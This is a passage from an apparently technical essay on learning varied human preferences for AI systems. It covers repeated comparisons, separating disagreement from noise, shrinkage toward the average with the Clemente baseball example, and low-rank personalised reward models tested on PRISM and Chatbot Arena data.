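This is a real improvement for a small change in training. But symmetry fails in the cases that matter most for political inclusion, where a few people have much more at stake than everyone else. In the worked example, people prefer B by 0.05 on average. Three quarters of them differ from that average by 0.25 in A's favour, and a quarter by 0.75 in B's favour. The sign estimator would also choose A, because A wins most of the votes.

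Offering three options instead of two can also help. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that single answers to three-option questions can reveal how preferences are spread across a population, including whether it is polarised, even if each person only picks a favourite. Single answers to two-option questions cannot reveal this.

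For example, suppose replies to a message about grief differ only in religious content, scored 1 for a religious reply, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a secular one. In a polarised population, half the people put a weight of 3 on religious content and half put a weight of −3. In an indifferent population, everyone's weight is 0. A vote between any two of these replies splits 50/50 in both populations. But if people choose among all three, the neutral reply gets a third of the votes in the indifferent population and only about 5% in the polarised one, because almost everybody there prefers either the religious or the secular reply.

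The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, holds only under several conditions. A person's value for a reply must be a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance or style. The replies must vary enough along all of those features, and which replies a person sees must not depend on her preferences. Extreme preferences must also be rare enough for the proof, which relies on averages, to hold. Developers can randomise which replies people see, but they are less likely to know every feature that people care about.

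A simulation shows how far the theory is from practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user choose once among phrases from a personality test. They then trained a separate model for each type of user their method detected. On pairs where guessing would score 50%, giving users three options instead of two raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposites and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. It lowered accuracy slightly for the third personality, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with plenty of data and the true personality labels scored between 71% and 77%. Three options made the opposed groups easier to detect, but with one choice per user, their models still achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing.

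### How many repeats a ranking needs

If people answer the same question more than once, their consistency is evidence of how strong their preferences are. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many repeats are needed to rank chatbots correctly by average value. In their model, each person places a value between 0 and 1 on every chatbot for every task, and these values can differ between people in any way. A researcher draws a person and a task at random, picks two chatbots, and has the person compare them d times on that task. The person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β, and each answer is independent of the earlier ones. The difficulty of ranking the chatbots correctly depends on the gap, the smallest difference in average value between any two chatbots.

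The obvious method estimates each person's preference from her d answers and then averages the estimates. It caps each estimate at 1, because no true difference in value can exceed 1, and this cap creates a bias. Suppose β = 5 and a person who prefers A by the full 1 answers ten times. She has a 93.5% chance of choosing A every time, which gives an estimate of 1. If she chooses B once, the estimate falls to 0.44. Because no set of answers can give an estimate above 1 to offset the low ones, her average estimate is 0.96. Averaging over a million people like her would still give about 0.96. This error of 0.04 is serious when the gap is only 0.05, as in the earlier example.

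In general, this bias can be on the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of repeats. The bias must be smaller than the gap, so the method needs on the order of 1/gap² repeats. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of repeats needed.

Aiyer and Shao's better methods remove most of the bias. Two of them rely on writing the difference in value as an endless sum, where p is the person's chance of choosing A:

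difference = (1/β) × [(p − (1−p)) + (p² − (1−p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1−p)³)/3 + …]

Here p² is the chance that she chooses A twice in a row, p³ the chance that she chooses it three times in a row, and so on. A researcher can estimate the second term without bias from two answers and the third from three. Stopping after d terms leaves an error that shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each further term. The number of repeats therefore needs to grow only with log(1/gap), so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats.

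No method can improve on this logarithmic growth. The probability of any sequence of d answers depends only on powers of p up to p^d. Two populations can have the same average for each of those powers and still rank the chatbots in opposite orders.

For example, suppose 67.6% of people prefer A by 0.2 and 32.4% prefer B by 0.8, so that B leads by 0.12 on average. A second population is the same but with A and B swapped, so that A leads by 0.12. If everyone answers twice, the results are the same in both populations, with 36% choosing A both times, 36% choosing B both times, and the rest choosing each once. A third answer separates them, because 26% of the first population choose A all three times, compared with 32% of the second. Other pairs of populations would need a fourth answer or a fifth, and so on as the gap gets smaller.

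The number of repeats can be large even when it grows logarithmically, because the constants depend on β. At β = 5 and a gap of 0.05, the bound on the leftover error takes about 450 repeats to reach the level that Aiyer and Shao's proof requires. Nobody will answer the same question that many times, though fewer repeats may be enough in practice because the bound covers the worst case.

The randomised method is more practical because it draws the number of repeats separately for each person and task. Most people answer at most a few times, and a few answer many times. The method gives later terms more weight to make up for the people who stopped early. If one person in eight reaches the fourth repeat, the fourth term is multiplied by eight. The average number of repeats then stays below a constant however small the gap is, although the maximum still grows with log(1/gap). In simulations with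 gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, the average ranged from 1 to 2.24.

Aiyer and Shao also built simulated populations from LM Arena votes by sorting the prompts into 30 clusters and fitting separate scores for each. As they shifted the mix of tasks toward harder cases, the obvious method needed many more repeats, but the other three did not. The differences came from types of prompt, not individual voters, so the test provides little evidence about how much LM Arena's users disagree.

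These results weaken the case for requiring many answers from everyone when the goal is only to rank options for a population. A minority can give many answers instead, but they must be chosen at random. If enthusiasts choose to answer more, the method will give them extra weight. The developer also still needs many people, because repeated answers reduce the bias in each estimate but not the error from sampling too few people.

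### Telling disagreement from chance

Repeat answers can also help a developer find out why people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers raters who anonymously choose between two replies. If their votes split 50/50, there are at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation for the 50/50 split | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with herself when asked again | Would decline to choose |
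|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A and half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each explanation calls for a different response. A developer might average the answers if raters waver, personalise the system if they form two settled camps, or rewrite the question if nobody has a view. The developer cannot tell from anonymous forced choices which response is right. Asking the same rater twice identifies the settled camps, and letting raters decline to choose identifies the people with no preference.

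To measure the stable part of disagreement, Saravanan and colleagues score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. A rater's lean is the average score she would get if she answered many times, so someone who chooses A 90% of the time has a lean of 0.8. The average lean across raters is μ, and persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the leans around μ. It ranges from 0, when all raters have the same lean, to 1, when half always choose A and half always choose B.

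The product of two answers is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is (1 − average product) / 2. For two different raters, who answer independently, the average product is μ². For two answers from the same rater, it is the average of her squared lean, which equals μ² + τ. Therefore:

- Different raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²) / 2.
- A rater disagrees with herself with probability (1 − μ² − τ) / 2.
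- The gap between the two is τ / 2.

Suppose half the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. The votes split 50/50, so two randomly chosen raters disagree half the time. A rater asked twice contradicts herself 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Persistent disagreement, τ, is twice the 32-point gap between these rates, or 0.64, which is also the variance of leans of 0.8 and −0.8. If each rater answered only once, a 50/50 split would be compatible with any τ from 0 to 1, and a 55/45 split with any τ from 0 to 0.99.

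Saravanan and colleagues suggest that developers collect repeat answers from only a smaller sample of people, alongside the ordinary anonymous answers. In their simulations, 512 anonymous answers per question selected the right response only slightly more often than chance. Adding either repeat answers or an option to abstain solved part of the problem, and adding both reliably identified all three cases. The simulated raters behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show how real raters would respond.

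LM Arena already collects some of this information through its "tie" and "both are bad" buttons, but a developer who counts the two answers together still can't tell indifference from dissatisfaction.

Shirali and colleagues prove a related result about the strength of preferences. Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal how much the difference in value between two replies varies from person to person, at least for the broad class of estimation methods in common use. They approximate this variation from pairs of answers by the same person and use it to correct the standard training method. In a simulation with three types of user, the uncorrected method favoured compromise replies, while the corrected one favoured replies with the highest average value. The correction can only be approximate, because two answers per person are not always enough to determine which reply has the higher average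 value.

Shirali and colleagues got a further gain from richer data, in which every type of user labelled every pair. When they kept only the labels on which all types agreed, the reward model ranked replies correctly in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for the standard method. They also prove that, with more than three types of user, any method of this kind that is guaranteed to reach the right answer must discard the comparisons on which types disagree. They suggest avoiding this waste by training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

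### What the results assume, and whom they describe

The findings differ in what they try to learn and in how much they take for granted about people.

| Work | What it tries to learn | Answers from each person | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gölz and colleagues | Option with the highest average value | One comparison, or several for many standard methods | Bradley–Terry choices with the same β for everyone; otherwise any preferences |
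| Aouad and colleagues | Ranking by average value | One comparison | Bradley–Terry choices; preferences symmetric around the average |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Spread of preferences | One choice among three | Value is a weighted sum of known features; varied replies, shown independently of preferences |
| Aiyer and Shao | Ranking by average value | Repeats of one comparison | Bradley–Terry choices with a known β; independent repeats |
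| Saravanan and colleagues | Source of disagreement on one question | Two answers from some raters, an option to abstain for others | Independent repeats; people with no preference guess evenly |
| Shirali and colleagues | Variation in strength of preference | Two linked comparisons | A known formula for choices; independent answers given a person's type |

The assumption that repeat answers are independent is probably the weakest of these, because people remember what they said. Suppose every rater is equally likely to give either of two answers, but on half of the repeat questions raters remember their earlier answer and repeat it. A rater would then contradict herself 25% of the time instead of 50%, and the formula would give a persistent disagreement of 0.5 when the true figure is 0. Leaving a few weeks between repeats would help, but some raters would not come back. Even an accurate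 figure does not show that people hold different values. Saravanan and colleagues point out that raters may differ consistently because they read the instructions differently.

All six rows describe populations, and a developer could know a population perfectly and still know little about one person in it. In the worked example, where 75% of people prefer A slightly and 25% prefer B strongly, someone who votes once for B has only a 55% chance of belonging to the group that prefers B. Two more votes for B from her would raise that chance to 94%, but more votes from other people would not change it.

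## What does shrinkage toward the average do to a person with little data?

A developer can keep people who give few answers and pull the estimates of their preferences toward an average, which statisticians call shrinkage. This makes estimates more accurate for most people but less accurate for those whose preferences are far from the average.

### How much a person's own answers count

Suppose a company asks users to rate how much religious content they want in replies about grief. On its scale, 0 is the population mean and higher numbers mean more religious content. (Ratings make the arithmetic simpler than comparisons, but shrinkage has a similar effect on both.) The company estimates each user's preference with a weighted average:

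estimate = w × (mean of her answers) + (1 − w) × (population mean)

The best weight, w, depends on the number of answers she gave, n, and on two variances. The noise variance, s², measures how much one person's answers vary around her true preference. The variance between people, t², measures how much true preferences vary around the population mean.

A high w lets in more noise, which adds w² × s²/n to the expected squared error. A low w adds bias, because it pulls her toward a mean she may not share. Averaged over the population, that bias adds (1 − w)² × t². The total is smallest when

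w = n t² / (n t² + s²)

Her own answers and the population mean get equal weight when n = s²/t². With s² = 1 and t² = 0.25, that happens at four answers. The estimate for a person with fewer than four answers depends more on other people than on her, even though no rule excludes anyone. The weight on her own answers rises gradually, from 20% after one answer to 33% after two and 71% after ten.

The number of answers she needs also depends on how much other people disagree. If t² were 0.04 instead of 0.25, she would need 25 answers before her own counted for half of the estimate. So in a population that mostly agrees, someone with unusual views must give more answers before the estimate reflects them than she would in a divided population, even if her views and consistency are the same in both.

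To work out the right weight, a developer needs repeat answers from at least some people, because single answers can't separate s² from t².

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose Rosa, the religious rater, has a true preference of 1.5 and gives two answers. Her answers get a third of the weight, so on average the company will estimate her preference at 0.5. The standard deviation between people is also 0.5, so the company treats her as one standard deviation above the mean when she is actually three above it.

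With shrinkage, Rosa's expected squared error is about 1.06, of which 0.06 comes from noise and 1.00 from the pull toward the mean. If the company relied on her two answers alone, the error would be 0.50, all from noise. Shrinkage roughly doubles Rosa's error, but it reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.17 for someone whose true preference is 0.5.

In general, shrinkage helps a person if her true preference lies within √(2t² + s²/n) of the mean. The table compares two answers with ten, and its last column assumes that preferences follow a bell curve.

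| Answers | Error without shrinkage | Error with shrinkage, person at 0.5 | Error with shrinkage, Rosa at 1.5 | Helps people within this distance of the mean | Share of people it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 12% |

More answers greatly reduce the harm to Rosa. They also slightly increase the share of people who would be better off without shrinkage, because once people's own answers are a good guide, pulling an estimate away from those answers is more likely to be a mistake.

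Errors in the estimates affect which replies people receive. Suppose only the 8% of users whose true preference is above 0.7 want religious replies, and the company sends religious replies to anyone whose estimate is above 0.7. After two answers, Rosa would get religious replies 20% of the time with shrinkage and 87% of the time without it. A user with exactly average preferences would get unwanted religious replies less than 1% of the time with shrinkage and 16% of the time without it. Shrinkage therefore protects many typical users from random mistakes, but makes a predictable mistake about Rosa.

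### Clemente and the James–Stein result

The formula requires the variance between people, which developers have to estimate. In 1961, the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein showed that shrinkage can work even when the analyst estimates the weight from the same data. If the noise follows a bell curve with a known variance, their method has a lower expected total squared error than using the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The analyst must be estimating at least three quantities, or four if the method shrinks them toward their own average. Efron (2010) calls James and Stein's finding the most striking result in statistics since the Second World War in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*.

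The best-known demonstration, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975), used 18 baseball players' first 45 attempts at bat in the 1970 season to predict each player's batting average (the share of attempts that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente, who was known to be exceptionally good, to see how the method handled an extreme case.

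The method converted the players' averages to a scale on which luck alone has a variance of 1. If all 18 players had been equally skilled, their squared distances from the group mean would have added up to about 17. The actual total was about 19, so luck could explain most of the differences between players, and the method gave each player's own record only 21% of the weight. By the formula above, a player would have needed about 170 attempts before his own record counted as much as the group mean.

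Shrinkage reduced the total squared error of the predictions from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was closer to the later result for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the three exceptions.

| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| Jay Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Thurman Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |

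Shrinkage made Clemente's estimate only slightly worse that season. His early average was too high by 0.054, and the shrunken estimate was too low by 0.056. The case is troubling because baseball fans already knew from earlier seasons that he was unusually good, yet the method treated most of his success as luck. Efron writes that Clemente was learning too much from the experience of less talented players. He calls the question of how a statistician can protect unusual cases from too much evidence about everyone else the Clemente problem.

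James and Stein's result does not solve this problem because it concerns only the total error. Efron and Morris calculate that, with 18 players, shrinkage can raise the expected squared error for a single player to 4.60 times what it would be if he were judged on his own record. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) makes the same point about hospitals, where shrinkage makes some estimates less accurate but improves others by more than enough to compensate. It adds that people who use the method usually count every hospital's error equally, although some errors may matter more than others. For an AI system, adding up everyone's errors this way is a political choice, because it allows a large loss for Rosa if enough other people each gain a little.

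The result also doesn't show that the average is relevant to the person. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson discuss an example in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* in which a statistician estimates the 18 batting averages together with the share of foreign cars in Chicago. Shrinking all 19 numbers toward their average still lowers the expected total error, although cars have nothing to do with baseball. The estimate also depends on how the statistician records the data. Clemente failed in 60% of his early attempts, and recording that failure rate instead of his batting average and shrinking it toward 0.265 would imply a batting average above 0.400. The theorem would still hold for the group of players. A developer therefore can't justify comparing Rosa with a particular population just by showing that total accuracy improved.

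### Protecting unusual people, and what it costs

One remedy is to limit how far shrinkage can move anyone's estimate. Efron and Morris call this a limited-translation estimator. Ordinary shrinkage had moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56 standard deviations of noise, and one version of their method capped the movement at 0.68. This gave him an estimate of 0.351, close to his later 0.346. For any one player, the cap also lowered the largest possible expected error from 4.60 to 1.52 times the expected error of using his own record alone. It kept 80% of the expected improvement in total accuracy.

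The same cap made the prediction for Munson worse. He had started the season badly but went on to hit 0.316. Ordinary shrinkage raised his estimate from 0.178 to 0.244, but with the cap it rose only to 0.218. The cap increased total error for the 18 players from 5.01 to about 5.8, although a looser cap reduced it to about 4.5. Clemente's early average was extreme mainly because he was skilled, and Munson's mainly because he was unlucky, but 45 attempts were not enough to show the difference.

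Another remedy is to change the assumption about how common unusual people are. Ordinary shrinkage assumes that true preferences follow a bell curve, on which extreme values are very rare, so it attributes most of an extreme result to luck. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Cauchy, makes extreme values more common. Shrinkage then pulls people near the centre inward about as strongly as before, but largely leaves alone those who are clearly far from it.

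Pericchi and Perez (2026) applied this idea to the baseball data in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*. Replacing the bell curve with a Cauchy distribution raised Clemente's estimate from 0.290 to 0.314 and lowered total squared error by 5%. Two more elaborate versions lowered it by 7%. They conclude that heavy-tailed distributions help both the exceptional player and the group. But the version with the lowest total error estimated Clemente at 0.291, almost the same as under ordinary shrinkage.

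Heavy tails also help less when a person has given little data. Suppose Rosa's answers average 1.5. With a bell curve, her estimate would be 0.50 after two answers and 1.07 after ten. With a Cauchy distribution whose middle half covers the same range, it would be about 0.72 after two and 1.35 after ten. Two answers are too few to rule out luck, even when the distribution allows for some unusual people. The data may not show which distribution is right, either. When Pericchi and Perez compared their models, two standard tests slightly favoured the bell curve, although the heavy-tailed models predicted better.

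A developer could also set the weight separately for each person. *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro, 2023) argues that conventional shrinkage creates a "tyranny of the majority" because other people's data determine how much to trust each person's. Its method sets the weight using only the person's own history, although it still pulls her estimate toward a common mean. In one version, two earlier observations determine how much to trust a third. The third gets 91% of the weight if the earlier two were 1.4 and 1.6, but only 42% if they were 0 and 3, because the person then seems less consistent.

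Individual weights are appealing because they reward consistency instead of conformity. But consistency is hard to judge from a short history. With a noise variance of 1, two answers from the same person will fall within 0.2 of each other 11% of the time by chance. Giacomini and colleagues found that the most direct estimate of individual weights could perform poorly for this reason. They recommend weights that limit the worst possible loss compared with the best choice of weight, though even these require more than one answer from the person.

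Finally, a developer can shrink people toward the mean of a group they belong to instead of the mean of the whole population. Suppose religious users have an average preference of 1.0. If the weight on Rosa's own answers stays at a third, her expected estimate rises from 0.50 to 1.17, much closer to her true 1.5. But Miriam, who is also religious, prefers secular condolences, and her true preference is −0.5. Her expected estimate is −0.17 when shrunk toward the population mean and 0.50 when shrunk toward the religious mean. The second estimate is further from her true preference because the developer is now assuming she is like most religious users.

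The choice of group matters too, because many groupings predict little about their members. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained how raters in the PRISM dataset used a scale from 0 to 100, since some people give high scores to everything and others spread their scores more widely. Only the relationship between gender and how high people's scores were in general survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. These scoring habits are not the same as preferences, and religion may well predict what people want to read about grief. But a developer should check that a group's members are alike before using its mean to fill in what one of them hasn't said.

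### Where the same pull enters AI systems

Developers of AI systems often shrink people toward an average without using the formula directly. One common way is to give each person her own parameters, the numbers that describe her preferences in the model, and add a penalty for moving them away from a shared centre. In the grief example, the company would choose the estimate that minimises

(n / s²) × (estimate − mean of her answers)² + (1 / t²) × (estimate − population mean)²

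The solution is exactly the weighted average above. A stronger penalty is equivalent to assuming that people differ less. If the developer picks the penalty that gives the best average accuracy across users, people near the centre will mostly determine how strongly it pulls everyone else toward the average.

The amount of shrinkage also depends on the form of the penalty. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2022) studies models that learn from many separate datasets, each of which could come from a different person. It penalises an estimate's distance from the centre without squaring it, which limits how far the estimate can move from the person's own average, much like Efron and Morris's cap. If the centre is 0 and the limit is 0.5, someone whose answers average 1.5 gets an estimate of 1.0. Someone whose answers average 0.4 gets exactly 0, so the model records no difference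 between her and the centre.

Duan and Wang prove that, with a suitable limit, the error for each dataset is never much worse than it would be without shrinkage. This protects individuals in a way that James and Stein's method doesn't, but the protection is weak when people have given very few answers. For 1,000 people with two answers each and a noise variance of 1, the limit in the proof is about 18. On the company's scale, where nearly everyone's true preference is between −1.5 and 1.5, a limit that large would give almost everyone the same estimate. A developer can choose a smaller limit, but then the proof no longer applies.

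Starting every user from the same point has a similar effect. Cai and colleagues describe each user's preferences as a mixture of shared scoring functions. Every user begins with the same mixture, and the system adjusts it in a few small steps to fit her answers. If each step closed a tenth of the remaining gap between her current estimate and what her answers indicate, 73% of the original gap would remain after three steps. Stopping early therefore keeps her estimate close to the starting point, even though the method's formulas don't include an average.

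Cai and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the starting point that performs best on average can neglect users with unusual needs. They therefore give more weight in training to users whose preferences the system predicts badly. This can move the starting point toward such users, but someone who has given only a few answers still begins from a description of other people. The weighting may also favor people who answered carelessly, since they are hard to predict too.

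Other systems assume in advance how types of user are distributed. In variational preference learning, an encoder turns a user's comparisons into a short numerical profile, and a decoder uses the profile to score replies. During training, a penalty keeps profiles close to a standard bell curve centred on zero. Like shrinkage, this prevents a few answers from having too much influence.

Shrinkage toward the average is sometimes complete. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that when data are sparse and the decoder is powerful, the decoder can learn to ignore the users' profiles, so the system scores replies identically for everyone. They tested this by giving each user an imaginary opposite who preferred every reply that user had rejected. The opposite's profile was roughly a mirror image of the user's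 when the model worked, but almost the same as the user's when it failed.

This goes further than the formula, which gives no weight to a person's own answers only if everybody has the same preferences, and these simulated users plainly had different ones. Kim and Kim blame noisy feedback and the difficulty of compressing complicated text into a short profile, as well as sparse data. They reduce the problem by training the encoder to give users with opposite preferences mirror-image profiles. Other developers could use the same test on any system advertised as personalised, since a model that can't distinguish Rosa from someone with exactly opposite preferences is not using her answers.

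### Why shrinkage is still often better for the person

Rosa's example makes shrinkage look worse than it usually is, because it starts from her true preference, while the company sees only her two answers. Among all users whose two answers average 1.5, the average true preference is 0.5, and fewer than one in 100 have a true preference of 1.5 or more. Most have moderately religious preferences and happened to give high ratings. If the company took every such pair of answers at face value, it would describe Rosa correctly but misdescribe nearly all the others.

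The baseball data support this defence. According to Pericchi and Perez, predicting the same average for all 18 players produced less than a third of the squared error of using each player's own record as the prediction. Someone with an extreme record can also benefit from shrinkage. Munson, for example, would have had good reason to object if a team had judged him only on his first 45 attempts.

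Raj found similar evidence when testing ways to predict the scores that 1,394 PRISM raters would give chatbot replies. Converting reward-model scores to ratings the same way for everyone gave a typical error of 25.52 points out of 100. Fitting a separate conversion for each rater reduced the error to 23.73, and shrinking those individual fits toward the average reduced it further to 23.33. Most of the improvement came from using each person's own data, but shrinking the individual fits made predictions more accurate for 77% of raters.

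The test provides little evidence about people who give two or three ratings because it excluded anyone with fewer than six, although this removed only two people. It also measured only how well the system predicted the level of a person's scores, not which reply she preferred. Shrinkage left the accuracy of predicted choices at 68%, because changing how someone uses a scale does not normally change which of two replies she scores higher.

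The defence is strong when a developer knows only a few of a person's answers, but weaker when better evidence is easy to get. Fans could have used Clemente's earlier seasons, and Rosa could tell the company that she wants religious replies. A person who knows she is unusual has good reason to reject a method chosen to suit a randomly selected user, so a system that shrinks her estimate should let her see and correct it.

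Even when shrinkage is best for each individual, the resulting estimates can make people look more alike than they are. Among 10,000 people who each answer twice, about 455 will have true preferences at least 1.0 from the mean, but shrinkage would place only about five people that far out. Taking their answers at face value would exaggerate the differences, placing about 2,480 people there.

Shrinkage can also distort the average for a group. If 100 people with Rosa's preferences each answer twice, the noise in their raw answers mostly cancels out, and the average will be close to 1.5. The average of their shrunken estimates will be close to 0.5, because shrinkage pulled all of them in the same direction. A company can reasonably use shrunken estimates to decide what to show each user, but it should use people's original answers to estimate what a group prefers.

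## How many answers does it take to model one person?

Shrinkage uses an average to fill in what a person has not said. A developer can often do better by learning which preferences tend to go together. If most people who like detailed replies also like worked examples, one answer about detail is evidence about both. This greatly reduces the number of answers a person must give, but only if their preferences fit the patterns.

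### Learning a person alone or as a mixture

Suppose a company wants to predict how 10,000 users would rank 1,000 replies. If it modelled each user separately, it would have to learn 1,000 scores per user, or 10 million in all. A low-rank model assumes that everyone's scores are mixtures of a few shared patterns, such as a taste for detail or for warmth. With five patterns, the company would have to learn only 55,000 numbers. Each reply needs five, which measure how strongly it has qualities such as detail or warmth, and each user needs five weights, which measure how much she cares about each quality.

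Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, prove that the comparisons needed shrink in a similar way. With r patterns, the average user must supply about

r × (1 + items / users)

comparisons, which is 5.5 in the example. About five of these go toward learning the user's own weights, and the other half is her share of the work of learning the patterns. With only 1,000 users, each would have to supply ten comparisons, and with 100 users, 55. With a million users the figure would still be about five, so recruiting more people cannot bring it below the number of patterns.

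These figures leave out logarithmic factors and an unknown constant, so a developer can't use them as a minimum. With the logarithms included, the formulas give about 480 comparisons per user for the shared model and about 34,500 for a user modelled alone. Under the guarantee Park and colleagues prove, halving the avoidable error takes about four times as many comparisons.

The guarantee also assumes that users give fairly similar numbers of comparisons. If one user gives 20 times as many as the average user, the limit on the error becomes at least 20 times looser. The limit applies to the average error over all users, so predictions for a few people can be very poor even when the limit holds.

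### People the shared patterns leave out

Suppose the company's patterns cover detail and warmth but not religious content. Rosa compares two replies about grief that are equally detailed and warm, one religious and one secular. The replies score the same on each pattern, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice, whatever weights it gives her and however many such questions she answers.

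The model could even learn the wrong preference from her answers. If the religious replies she sees also tend to be warmer, the model will fit her choices by giving her a high weight on warmth, and the company will send her warm secular replies.

The company can fix this by adding a pattern for religious content. It can learn the pattern from many users' answers if many of them care about religion, but if only Rosa does, it must rely on her answers alone, and most of the saving disappears.

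### How a low-rank reward model fits a new user

A chatbot can produce an endless variety of replies, so developers can't learn a separate score for each one. Instead, they train a model that takes a prompt and a reply and calculates a score for each pattern. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), *LoRe*, and Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling all take this approach. All three learn the patterns and the training users' weights together, from comparisons labeled by user.

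The two methods treat prolific users differently at this stage. *LoRe* averages each training user's errors before combining them across users, so a person with four comparisons affects the patterns as much as one with 400. Shenfeld and colleagues add up the errors over all comparisons, so people who answer more have more influence.

When a new user arrives, both methods keep the patterns fixed and learn only her weights. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

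P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

where w₁ is her weight on the first pattern and d₁ is how much higher A scores than B on that pattern.

Suppose Rosa joins a system whose two patterns are religious content and detail. Under Shenfeld and colleagues' method, both her weights start at 0. Her first question offers two equally detailed replies that differ by 2 in religious content, and she picks the more religious one. The method then fits weights that make this choice likely, while a penalty on large weights shrinks them toward zero. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, her weight on religious content becomes 0.52 and her weight on detail stays at 0. The model now gives her a 74% chance of choosing the more religious reply in a similar pair.

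The method then picks the question whose answer it is least sure about. In this example, where each question varies only one pattern, its uncertainty about a weight is

1 / (1 + sum of d² × p × (1 − p))

where p is the predicted chance of her choice and the sum covers the questions she has answered about that pattern. Her first answer lowered the uncertainty about religious content from 1 to 0.56, while the uncertainty about detail is still 1. The next pair should therefore differ in detail, and a language model can write one to order. In a test with simulated users, 15 questions selected this way worked as well as more than 40 selected at random.

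This search covers only the patterns the system already has. If none of them involves religious content, the search gives the system no basis for asking Rosa about it, and better question selection will only make the system's estimates of her other tastes more certain.

*LoRe* uses whatever comparisons a person has made. It also requires her weights on the patterns to be zero or positive and to add up to 1, so her scores are a weighted average of the patterns' scores. If three patterns favour a religious reply over a secular one by 3, 0 and −1, the model cannot describe anyone who prefers the secular reply by more than 1. Shenfeld and colleagues allow negative weights, so their method can describe a person who dislikes what a pattern rewards.

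### What a few comparisons can achieve

*LoRe*'s test on PRISM produced the most encouraging result with human data. The method learned the patterns from 643 people, then fitted weights for 643 others using an average of 3.9 comparisons each. It correctly predicted 71% of the new people's remaining choices, compared with 61% for a single shared model.

Personalisation can bring a smaller gain when other people contribute more answers. On Reddit TL;DR, *LoRe* used 50 comparisons from each new worker and reached 66.2%, against 60.0% for the shared model. When each worker in the training group supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100, the shared model rose to 64.3% and *LoRe* to 66.7%, which narrowed the gap from 6.2 points to 2.4. More data about other people therefore provided some of the benefit that had seemed to come from personalisation.

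Shenfeld and colleagues had to rely mostly on simulated users. Their method learns patterns best when many people judge the same pair of replies, but PRISM participants seldom did because they each held their own conversations. So the researchers had language models play the participants and generate 50 judgments per prompt. Each extra pattern describes people more finely but adds another weight to estimate, and with answers fixed at 40 per user, accuracy improved little beyond six patterns.

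They also ran one experiment with 28 human volunteers, each of whom compared 30 pairs of replies. They used the first 15 comparisons to learn the volunteer's weights. In the last 15, the volunteer chose between a standard GPT-4o reply and a version adapted to her. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This shows that patterns learned from simulated people can be useful to real people, but not how much of the benefit was personal, because some adaptations may have pleased nearly everyone. Offering each volunteer a reply adapted to somebody else would have tested that.

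### When a few answers are worse than none

Personalisation can also make predictions worse. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a user's past choices, describe her tastes, write a scoring guide, and score new replies. They tested it on 131 users of Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), whom earlier researchers had selected because their preferences seemed personal.

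| Past choices per user | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 64.6% | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 72.7% | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 72.5% | 1.6 points |

A shared reward model built on the same base model scored 67.2% on these users without using their past choices. P-GenRM scored lower with one example, about the same with two, and higher with three.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues go too far in concluding that at least three choices are needed to reveal a consistent pattern. They trained a separate version of the model for each number of examples, so the jump at three may partly reflect how training went. On PRISM, the version with three examples scored 65.3%, only two points above the shared model's 63.3%. Three other personalised methods did worse than the shared model, scoring between 57% and 58%.

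P-GenRM can also use the preferences of similar users. Combining 16 scorings based on the user's own choices with eight based on similar users raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 72.7% to 75.9%. Relying on similar users alone lowered it to 66.9%.

In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar danger when predicting people's survey answers. Their method, APLaud, first adapts a language model to everyone's answers, then trains a small set of extra parameters for each person, mostly by reweighting patterns from the first stage. It also gives each person a small correction outside those patterns, which could help someone like Rosa if she answers enough questions. They then reduced the training data for each person in two Pew surveys, one on gender and leadership and one on trust in science. The last column gives the macro-F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare answers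 as heavily as common ones.

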